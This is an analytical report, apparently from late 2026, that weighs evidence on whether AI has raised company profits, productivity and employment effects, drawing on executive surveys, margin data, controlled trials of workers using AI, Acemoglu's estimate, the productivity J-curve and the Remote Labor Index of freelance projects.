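| PwC | 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries, 30 September–10 November 2025 | Higher revenue or lower costs from AI in the past 12 months | 44% |
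| Wharton | 801 executives, published in autumn 2025 | Positive returns on AI investments | About 75% |

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the questions. An executive can count a project as a positive return because it saved a department some time, even if it made no visible difference to the whole company's operating profit. The samples also differ, so the move from 44% to 75% does not show a change in how well AI works.

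TechTarget's *Breaking through the enterprise AI plateau* used McKinsey's 2025 figures as evidence that gains were levelling off. One year's survey cannot show that, but two can at least suggest it. The share of organisations that saw AI affect their profits was flat, since a fall from 39% to 37% is well within chance for samples of this size. Over the same year, the share of organisations using AI that had begun to scale it across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. This rise in serious use, without a rise in the share seeing an effect on profits, is the best survey evidence for an enterprise ceiling.

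A count of firms with any gain could miss growth in the size of the gains, because a company whose gain rose from 1% of profit to 4% would count the same in both years. McKinsey's figures for "high performers", which attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and call its value significant, are a partial check. High performers made up about 6% of respondents in both 2025 and 2026. Smaller gains could still have grown, but not enough to move many firms past the 5% threshold.

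Gains within departments were more common, though mostly modest. When Tinkoff and colleagues asked about costs in each business function, respondents most often reported savings in supply chain management, where about four in ten had them, and most of those put the saving at 10% or less. Among respondents who used AI at work, 80% said it had improved their own productivity. Nearly three-quarters of the people answering that question were senior managers or above, but junior staff gave similar answers.

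PwC's headline finding is that 56% of chief executives saw neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, while 12% saw both. The 56% includes the 42% of all respondents who reported no change in revenue or costs. The other 14% or so reported lower revenue or higher costs, usually higher costs, with no benefit on the other measure. Altogether, 22% of respondents said AI had raised their costs.

Many of these companies were barely using AI. Only 22% of the chief executives said they used it to a large extent to generate demand, and the shares were lower for support services, products, strategy and fulfilment. Results from firms that have hardly used AI are weak evidence of the most a firm could gain from it. Among the 12% with both benefits, 44% had applied AI extensively to their own products and services, compared with 17% of the rest.

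Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, told The Wall Street Journal that the picture of companies "stuck in pilot mode" was outdated and wrong, and that many were getting real value. McKinsey's figures support him on pilots, but they suggest that only a minority of companies are getting value that shows up in their accounts.

### Why margins have not moved

Accounts have an advantage over surveys because nobody has to estimate how much of the result is due to AI, but they also don't show how much is. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compares the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the seven raised their profit margins from around 15% of revenue to 25%, while the other 493 stayed at around 10% (Rogelberg,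 2026, *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype*).

The rise in margins at the seven is poor evidence that using AI pays, because Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet rent out computing power. Slok (2026) writes in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* that the boom shows up in "the sellers' margins, not the buyers'". The other 493 companies include chipmakers and software firms, so they don't quite represent the economy outside technology. But when Slok examined the non-technology sectors one by one in August 2026, the result was no better. Health care margins had halved since 2015, consumer staples margins had stayed near 6%, and the few improvements looked like an ordinary recovery.

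By 24 October Slok was making a stronger claim, writing in Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Lichtenberg (2026) adds in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker was also rising at the seven and flat elsewhere.

The margins can't support a claim as strong as "zero." Suppose McKinsey's survey answers held exactly for 493 companies of equal size: 6% of them owe 5% of their profit to AI, another 31% owe it 2% (an invented figure), and the rest owe it nothing. Total profit would be about 0.9% higher than without AI, which would raise a 10% margin to 10.1%, a change too small to see on a chart. Slok's flat line is therefore compatible with what managers report, and it rules out large gains across the 493 only if companies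 kept those gains as profit.

Companies may not have kept the savings from AI. Suppose a firm has sales of $100 million and costs of $90 million, including $30 million for payroll, and AI lets it cut payroll by $2 million. If prices hold, its margin rises from 10% to 12%. But its rivals can buy the same models, and competition for customers then pushes prices down until each firm's profit is back to $10 million. The firm now has sales of $98 million, costs of $88 million and a margin of 10.2%, and its customers have received the $2 million saving through lower prices.

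Slok's figures on revenue per worker count against this as the main explanation. The imaginary firm cut its payroll by nearly 7% and its sales fell 2%, so its sales per worker should have risen by about 5%, but Slok finds no such rise outside the seven.

Another possibility is that firms never turned the saved time into money. The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech could take "well beyond* argues that gains in knowledge work are hard to measure, so managers cannot act on them and daily operations absorb them. BCG's 2026 survey of about 12,000 frontline employees, which Rogelberg describes, fits this account. About 42% said regular use of AI saved them eight hours a week, while their employers paid the same wages as before plus the price of the AI. Most said they had little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and half were not putting it into more strategic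 work.

The Wall Street Journal gives the example of an insurer handling a minor car accident. The insurer uses AI to speed up the paperwork but keeps every layer of review, so the claim still has to wait for several people to review it. An insurer that rebuilt the process could have AI assess the damage from the customer's photographs, approve the claim and trigger payment almost at once.

Spending on AI can also cancel out the savings. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School studied Ricoh, a digital services company that used AI for routine insurance claims processing. Ricoh paid about $500,000 to consultants and $200,000 a month in AI fees, and the work cost three times as much as having employees do it. The staff shrank only from 44 to 39, so the fees came to around $60,000 a year for each remaining employee. Yet the division eventually tripled its productivity. If that means claims per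 worker, it was handling over two and a half times as many claims as before. Ricoh would have appeared in a survey as a failure or a success depending on when the survey was taken.

Factors other than AI also affect margins. Almost a third of the chief executives PwC surveyed expected tariffs to lower their company's net margin in the following year, and such a drop could easily cancel a small gain from AI.

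Slok (2026) wrote in June that software firms could put AI to use almost overnight, while health care, banking, manufacturing and other regulated or capital-intensive sectors would first have to redo their processes and data handling. Slok worried that share prices assume quick returns and would fall painfully if gains took "five years rather than five months". In February, Fortune (2026) had quoted Slok as saying "Maybe not" about a possible J-curve, in which the benefits show up in the data only after a delay. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, expects the investment to eventually raise productivity and profits across the economy.

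### Whether adoption is still rising

McKinsey's respondents were not giving up AI, as they presumably would if their companies had decided it was not worth having. The share whose organisations regularly used AI in at least one function rose from 78% in the survey before 2025's to 88% in 2025 and 89% in 2026. That share has little room left to grow, but organisations were still extending AI to more functions, with 56% using it in three or more, up from 51%.

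The growth in agents came almost entirely from big companies. Among organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, the share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22%. This is surprising given Amodei's point that large companies adopt later than start-ups. Large companies may be slower to start but then better able to pay for installation.

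McKinsey's sample is a poor guide to adoption across the whole economy. The US Census Bureau asks a broad sample of American businesses whether they have recently used AI. Most American businesses are small, so its figure is far below McKinsey's and has more room to rise after big companies have all adopted AI. Ramp, which issues company payment cards, compiles an index from what its customers pay for AI products. Card records do not depend on memory, but they miss free tools and staff who use their own accounts, and they cover only Ramp's customers.

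Usage has grown much faster than the number of users. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that companies sent eight times as many ChatGPT messages as a year earlier. Organisations that built directly on OpenAI's models each used, on average, 320 times as many "reasoning" tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, and AI companies charge by the token. OpenAI sells the products it is reporting on, and tokens measure the cost of AI rather than its benefit. Token counts are also easy to inflate. Rogelberg describes how Meta and other technology companies encouraged use with internal leaderboards, and employees used tokens for the sake of it.

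By the autumn of 2026 the cost of AI had begun to matter to companies. Slok wrote in October that mainstream companies were "pulling back" and treating tokens as a cost to control, while Ramp's data showed start-ups with venture capital spending more and more. McKinsey's respondents had seemed keener in May and June, when 60% expected their organisations to invest more in AI over the next year, though 20% said that running costs had already limited their use. These accounts may both be right, because a company that moves routine work to a cheaper model spends less on tokens without using AI any less. Adoption was still deepening in mid-2026, at least in large companies, but the evidence for the autumn covers only spending, which appeared to be rising at start-ups and falling at many other companies.

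Hatzius has also noticed that, among American industries outside manufacturing, those where more firms use AI in their regular work now tend to have slower employment growth and higher unemployment. Other causes could produce that correlation, but it would be a little odd if AI made no difference to the firms that use it.

### Weak models or slow organisations

These surveys all cover models that are now out of date. PwC's chief executives described the year to autumn 2025 and McKinsey's respondents the year to mid-2026, so neither group could have been describing GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Installing a tool takes months, so a company's results reflect even older models. This lag would matter little if AI stopped improving, but at the present rate of improvement a survey can miss a real jump in usefulness for a year or more.

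The surveys also depend on impressions. To say how much profit is due to AI, a manager has to imagine the same company without it. Managers have a mixed record on such matters. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026 only 14% said it had. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern. (The share expecting cuts has since risen to 39%.)

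The consultants and executives whom TechTarget interviewed mostly blame the organisations. Chris Willis of the software company Domo calls it "magical thinking" to give everyone the tools and wait for them to work out what to do. People who sell software and advice on using it have an interest in this explanation. The analyst Benedict Evans puts more of the blame on the models. He told The Wall Street Journal that they are very good at some things and surprisingly bad at others, and that companies often learn which only after they have committed. In October, Slok also questioned AI's ability more than how companies install it, saying that AI might be a great calculator but that intelligence in business is "mostly judgment".

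McKinsey's survey allows a rough comparison of the two explanations, because all its respondents can buy much the same models. Nearly three-quarters of the 92 high performers had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429 respondents. Large gains were therefore about seven times as common among organisations that had redesigned their workflows, where roughly 67 of 424 (16%) were high performers, as among those that had not, where roughly 25 of 1,097 (about 2%) were.

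Redesigning workflows may not have caused the high performance. Firms whose work suits AI would have more reason to redesign it, and more to gain. By the same calculation, about five in six of the organisations that had redesigned their workflows were still not high performers, though some may have finished only recently. If that share has not fallen in a year or two, despite better models and more time for the changes to take effect, slow organisational change will be a much weaker explanation for the limited gains.

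Ali and colleagues think that firms lack the measurements to tell. Models do well on tests of professional tasks, such as GDPval, but a bank needs to know whether a particular system is reliable on its own documents with its own staff checking the output. Leaving out set-up costs, rework and any change in quality, their estimate of what AI is worth comes to this:

Value per task = (hours by hand − hours of review) × hourly cost − running cost − (error rate × share of errors missed × cost of an error)

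The paper's formula subtracts review time twice, apparently by mistake. Firms seldom measure its last term, the expected loss from errors that reviewers miss. Suppose 1.6% of a system's outputs contain an error, reviewers miss 30% of those, and each missed error costs $20,000. The expected loss is then $96 per task, enough to cancel the savings from an hour of a well-paid analyst's time. Ali and colleagues suspect that reviewers miss more than 30% of errors in fluent, well-referenced drafts, but they have not yet tested this.

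Parts of the method were tested at a large international bank. When models drafted sections of credit memos, human graders found that the best model made unsupported statements in 1.6% of sentences, against a target of under 5%. In another trial, staff estimated that rewriting a procedure by hand took 27.4 hours on average and that correcting an AI's version took 2.9 hours. The results are encouraging, but staff estimated the 27.4 hours from memory, the 2.9-hour figure covers only seven of the ten documents, and nobody checked whether the rewrites had dropped a step that regulators require. The bank did not record its sample sizes or show any effect on profit.

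The method could show whether the obstacle is a weak model or a slow organisation, because it requires a firm to change one part while keeping everything else fixed. If a new model brings a large gain in the old workflow, the old model was the obstacle. The organisation was the obstacle if the same model does much better once the firm changes its documents, tools or review. The bank compared two models on its credit memos but did not record whether they worked under the same conditions.

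## Why faster workers have not meant much higher productivity

Company surveys rely on guesses about how work would have gone without AI. Controlled experiments avoid this weakness by giving AI to some workers but not others, or allowing it on some tasks but not others. Several early experiments found that AI made people at least 15% more productive at particular tasks. Yet American output per hour is growing at close to its average rate since 1947. Most of the gain on individual tasks does not carry through to the whole economy, and the models' limitations are only part of the reason.

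### Trials of AI at work

One of the best-known studies looked at a software company that began giving its customer-support staff an AI assistant in late 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The assistant, built on an early OpenAI model, suggested replies during text chats. Because the company introduced it gradually, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond could compare staff who had it with those who did not yet, among about 5,000 in total. The assistant raised the number of issues staff resolved per hour by about 15%. Novices gained around twice that, while the most experienced staff became barely faster and the quality of their work slipped slightly. The assistant was trained on the company's best chats, so its suggestions mostly gave novices knowledge that experienced staff already had.

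In 2023 a team that included Ethan Mollick gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at BCG. On a set of realistic tasks, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better answers than those without it. But on a business problem that the team had written expecting GPT-4 to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The team called the uneven boundary between what AI does well and badly a "jagged frontier". Both studies used models that are now outdated, but they still show how much an average gain depends on which tasks and workers the researchers choose.

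METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, got the opposite result in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The developers picked 246 tasks from their to-do lists, on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, and they accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. They still believed AI had made them faster, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points.

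METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, AI cut time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new recruits. Both estimates are consistent with AI making no difference, since the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits.

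METR does not trust these numbers, mainly because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. The missing people and tasks are probably those that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than the one it measured.

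A re-analysis suggests how much the missing tasks matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI sped up work by 6% across the whole trial, but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was about 25% faster. Holding back promising tasks would therefore have lowered the average. But 12% is far from the tenfold saving on the tasks that one developer avoided, and the trial cannot show how common such savings are.

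AI probably slowed experienced developers down in early 2025 and sped them up by the end of that year, though by how much is unclear. Developers' reluctance to give up AI is weaker evidence of a speedup than it seems, since those in the first trial thought AI was helping while it was slowing them down. METR published the later results seven months before GPT-6 Astra came out, so those results cover much weaker agents than companies can buy now.

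### A faster task and a more valuable week

Even an accurate measure of time saved can exaggerate a worker's gain in productivity. METR (2026) estimated from Claude Code transcripts that the work seven of its technical staff did with the agent in January 2026 would have taken them roughly 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the real gain, because people who do some tasks ten times as fast are unlikely to create ten times as much value.

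METR (2026) explains the gap with an imaginary engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and changing code. Each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. Then AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up writing documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight code changes.

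The old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, which is a gain of 33%. The new workload would once have taken 12 hours instead of eight, which is a gain of 50%. The increase in value lies between the two, because the extra code changes are worth something, but usually less than the ones the engineer already thought worth making. To put a number on it, METR assumes that

value = √(number of documents × number of code changes)

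which gives an increase of 41%. In a more extreme version, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and the three measures move much further apart.

| How to measure the gain | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for the old workload | 33% | 67% |
| Value produced | 41% | 124% |
| Time needed for the new workload | 50% | 200% |

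In the right-hand column, the engineer could truthfully report working three times as fast while producing only about 2.2 times as much value. METR calls work a "Cadillac task" if someone takes it on only because AI has made it quick, such as building an interactive dashboard that looks good but matters little to the project. A worker who does many such tasks will save a lot of time on work nobody would have paid for before.

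METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI had made them three times as fast, but that it had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Even those answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers have misjudged AI before, gave lower figures than any other group. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could check public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also lean towards enthusiasts.

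The respondents estimated that in March 2025 AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's first trial was under way at the time, and it found that AI slowed developers down. The two groups did different work, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but the comparison is a good reason to adjust the later estimates downward too.

Technical workers are also better placed than most to benefit from AI. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbots in Denmark to official pay records for 2023 and 2024. Users in 11 occupations thought chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, but their pay and hours had not changed measurably.

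A firm's customers may not benefit when one worker gets faster. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* attributes this to "bottleneck" tasks, the slow steps that hold up everything else. At the insurer, for example, AI sped up the paperwork, but claims still had to wait for layers of review.

Some gains shrink simply because the task is a small part of the company's work. Staff who resolve 15% more issues per hour spend about 13% less time on each one. If chats take up 70% of their day, that saves about 9% of their paid time. If their pay makes up a tenth of the company's costs, the company saves about 0.9%, before paying for the AI. The 70% and the tenth are invented, but no realistic figures would turn a 15% gain in customer support into a 15% gain for the company.

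### Acemoglu's sum

The same arithmetic works for a whole economy. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of an economy add up. Daron Acemoglu is an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate. As long as AI works by making particular tasks cheaper,

gain in productivity ≈ share of output in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

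Acemoglu reaches the share in two steps. Tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up make up about 19.9% of the economy. Acemoglu assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6%. The cost saving comes from averaging the customer-support study with an experiment on professional writing, which gives a saving of 27% in labour costs. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of the work, so the total saving is 14.4%. The sum is then

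0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07% a year. This is a gain in total factor productivity, which compares output with the labour and capital that went into it. Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66% is too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and lowers the estimate to about 0.53%.

The multiplication is sound for small changes, but the inputs are old. The 23% comes from a study of what it would cost a firm to build a computer vision system, which is software that recognises images. Renting a language model involves quite different costs. The 27% comes from models released in 2022 or earlier, which could suggest a reply or draft a memo but could not carry out a long task alone.

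The answer is very sensitive to these inputs. In the table below, only the top row is Acemoglu's. The other rows use the same formula but replace one or both inputs with illustrative values.

| Share of output in affected tasks | Saving in labour costs | Saving in total costs | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 27% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 19.9% | 27% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 27% | 14.4% | 7.2% |
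| 50% | 80% | 42.8% | 21% |

The scenario in the bottom row would add about two percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the current rate. The formula becomes less accurate for changes this large, and it leaves out new products and scientific discoveries. Acemoglu thought AI was unlikely to transform science within ten years, but that now looks less certain.

An AI that met OpenAI's definition of AGI could do most economically valuable work, so it would belong near the bottom of the table or off it. Acemoglu gets 0.66% by assuming that firms will profitably use AI in 4.6% of the economy ten years from now. In effect, he assumes that AGI will not arrive by then or that hardly anyone will use it. His estimate is a reasonable forecast for someone who already accepts that assumption, but it is not evidence for it. Likewise, getting a boom by assuming 50% does not show that AGI is near.

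Estimates of AI's effect on productivity can differ widely even when their inputs look reasonable. As METR explains, Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic found that people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by pay, and estimated that Claude cuts the time those tasks take by 80%. After allowing for people doing more of whatever becomes cheaper, they estimated a productivity gain of around 17%. This is about 26 times Acemoglu's figure, and most of the difference comes from the saving per task rather than the share of tasks.

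METR thinks 17% is too high. The 80% comes from requests people chose to give Claude, which are probably those it handles best. Translating a paragraph into French may well go five times as fast with AI, but that does not mean a translator's whole job does. If people have switched to the kinds of translation that suit AI, they could save a lot of time on each request with almost no gain in value. Better inputs would have to come from tests on a fair sample of paid work, including the parts nobody thinks of giving to an AI.

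### Spending that the statistics miss

Brynjolfsson has a more optimistic explanation for weak productivity figures. Before firms can benefit from a technology like AI, they have to redesign their routines, train staff and invent new products, much as factories had to rebuild around electric motors. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that national accounts mostly leave out this investment, even though it creates something valuable for the firm.

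A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, who each produce one unit of output a year. When AI becomes available, it takes ten of them off their usual jobs for a year to redesign how the firm works. The redesign is worth ten units to the firm, but statisticians don't count it as output. The next year, the ten return to their usual jobs, and the redesign lets the 100 workers produce 108 units.

| Year | Output that statisticians count | Output including the redesign |
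|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 |
| Redesign | 90 | 100 |
| Afterwards | 108 | 108 |

Official productivity falls by 10% in the year of the redesign, even though the firm is producing as much as ever. It then rises by 20%, although the true rise is 8%. This dip and climb give the graph of official productivity roughly the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that, because of computer hardware and software, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed. An earlier version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so the official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over the next 13 years. It also found that AI's own effect on the figures was still small but growing. A hidden gain of 0.3 points a year would be several times Acemoglu's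 estimate, but much too small to hide an economy in which AI did most of the work.

The J-curve theory predicts bad figures now and good ones later, so it can be used to explain away any disappointing year unless its assumptions are checked. One assumption is that firms are investing in reorganisation. McKinsey's 2026 survey suggests that many are not, since only about 28% of the organisations in its comparison had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI. For the rest, the J-curve is a poor explanation of flat returns, because they have not made the main investment that is supposed to produce the later gains.

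The J-curve also requires productivity to rise eventually. If firms that reorganised in 2025 produce no more per worker by 2028 than similar firms that did not, and have stopped spending on the changes, the J-curve does not hold for AI. Comparing firms would be more convincing than watching national productivity, which a recession or a change in interest rates could move. However, the spending might never stop. If each new generation of models gives firms a reason to reorganise again, rapid progress in AI could itself keep measured productivity low for years.

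If the theory is right, official figures understate AI's effect while firms are investing and will overstate it when the benefits arrive. A sudden jump in output per hour would then be weaker evidence than it seemed that models had become more capable, because some of the jump would come from work firms had done years earlier.

### What the American figures show

Brynjolfsson believes the payoff has begun. In February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he estimated that American productivity had grown by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. Official revisions had just cut 2025 job gains from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had kept growing at a healthy pace, which implies higher productivity. He described this as the start of a "harvest phase", though Fortune adds that he wanted several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. The Decoder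 points out that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

The official productivity figures for 2025 were less impressive. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, which reprints the government's announcement, gives growth of 2.1% for the year, and 2.5% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Part of the difference may come from that last quarter. When Brynjolfsson wrote, forecasters expected GDP to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7%, but the output of businesses outside farming grew at only 1.5%.

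Growth has been much the same since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first estimated that output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. On 8 December the Bureau raised this to 2.4%. That revision of 0.3 percentage points is larger than four years of the gain Acemoglu expects from AI, so these statistics are too imprecise to show whether AI is having an effect of that size.

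Productivity growth in the United States improved after 2019, but it has not clearly sped up as businesses adopted AI. A rate of 2.4% is well above the 1.5% average between 2007 and 2019. But it is almost the same as the 2.3% average since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, and only slightly above the 2.2% average since 1947. The boom in building data centres can also raise output per hour by shifting work towards highly productive industries, whether or not anyone benefits from using AI.

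Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year over the 2020s, and *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* predicts that it will. Growth has averaged 2.3% for nearly seven years, so it would have to average less than about 0.8% a year until the end of 2029 for him to lose. But much of that lead dates from before companies used generative AI on any scale, so winning the bet would not show that AI was responsible.

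One part of the December release does look like evidence of gains from AI. At corporations outside finance, output per hour rose 5.0% over the year and profit per unit of output rose 18.7%. These corporations include the big technology companies, so the figures don't contradict the flat profit margins that Slok found elsewhere. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1%. If growth near 5% lasted for several years and spread beyond the companies that sell AI, it would be hard to keep saying that AI had done little for the economy.

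### Fewer jobs for young workers

Employment figures can show effects that averages for the whole economy hide. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, for firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

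The gap has grown from 15% in July 2025, mainly because firms are hiring fewer young people, not because more of them are leaving. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay has hardly changed. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall, and the study finds no sign of widespread job losses.

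Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education between occupations, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously hit young people hardest in the jobs where AI does the task itself. AI probably explains part of the gap, but the 19% figure does not measure its effect.

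Evidence from other countries is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. The Banque de France found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

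These findings come closer than any others so far to showing the labour substitution that an economic definition of AGI requires, but they are still far from meeting such a definition. They are also compatible with ordinary productivity figures. If young people in exposed jobs would otherwise make up 3% of the workforce, an illustrative figure, then a 19% shortfall is about 0.6% of all workers. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall and firms produced just as much without those workers, this would have raised output per worker by less than 0.2% a year since 2022.

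## Tests on real paid work

Hiring and wages depend on much besides AI, so they only indirectly show whether AI can replace paid labour. A more direct test is to give AI a job that somebody once paid for and judge whether the customer would have accepted the result. On the best-known test of this kind, the share of jobs with acceptable results rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

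### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, run the Remote Labor Index. As Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. It works like this:

1. The researchers buy old projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The freelancer hands over the brief, any files needed for the job and the finished work, and reports how long it took and what it cost.
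2. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and works alone until it submits its own version.
3. Three people compare the AI's version with the professional's. Each takes the part of a reasonable client and decides whether that client would accept the AI's work as what they had ordered.
4. The majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

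The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, and the median cost was $200. The averages are much higher, at 29 hours and $633, because a few projects took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time in the first round, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all the work failed. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. However, Mazeika and colleagues audited every AI version that the judges had accepted. They expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves and the decisions get harder.

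The choice of projects affects the score in both directions. The researchers left out tutoring and project management, because the worker has to deal with a client or a team, and search-engine optimisation, because the results take time to appear. Leaving these out probably raises the AI's score, but the researchers also left out back-end programming, which is hard to judge on screen and which AI does comparatively well. The remaining projects tend to be ones that a judge can look at or listen to. An AI that scored 100% might still be worse than people at much of the remote work that the index omits. But a second freelancer given the same briefs would presumably do worse than the first on some of them, so an AI could match the typical freelancer at a score below 100%.

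### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best score has risen at each stage, slowly at first. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

| When | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

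Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%. The judges had seen only 218 of its 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would still have scored 14.6%.

With 240 projects, luck could move a score near 40% by about six percentage points either way. Luck cannot explain the rise from 15.8% to 41.3%, but it could easily explain the one from 2.5% to 4.17%.

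Changes in the test are a bigger problem for the comparison. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that agents in the first round had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software. One project, modeling a set of earbuds in 3D and animating five of its features, took a professional 60 hours. Agents later had more time and more programs, and Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Cowork, a commercial agent product.

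By July 2026 the AI agents were tested under generous conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes giving them up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics chip when the work needed one. A second AI agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

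Better tools and larger budgets therefore account for some of the rise from 4.17% to 15.8%, and nobody has separated their effect from the model's. Models within the July round are easier to compare because they had much the same tools. Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and two and a half times as high as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (6.3%), though with three times the budget. The jump to 41.3% measures progress in the model only to the extent that Fable 5.2 had the same tools, budget and judges as Fable 5. Higher spending per project is unlikely to explain all of the jump, though, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a lower price per token for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

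The first agents often failed in basic ways. Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of the AI versions were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. By July the failures were subtler. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring for a new stone and produced a convincing picture of it, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety shows three Fable 5 projects as examples, and none of them would have passed as finished work.

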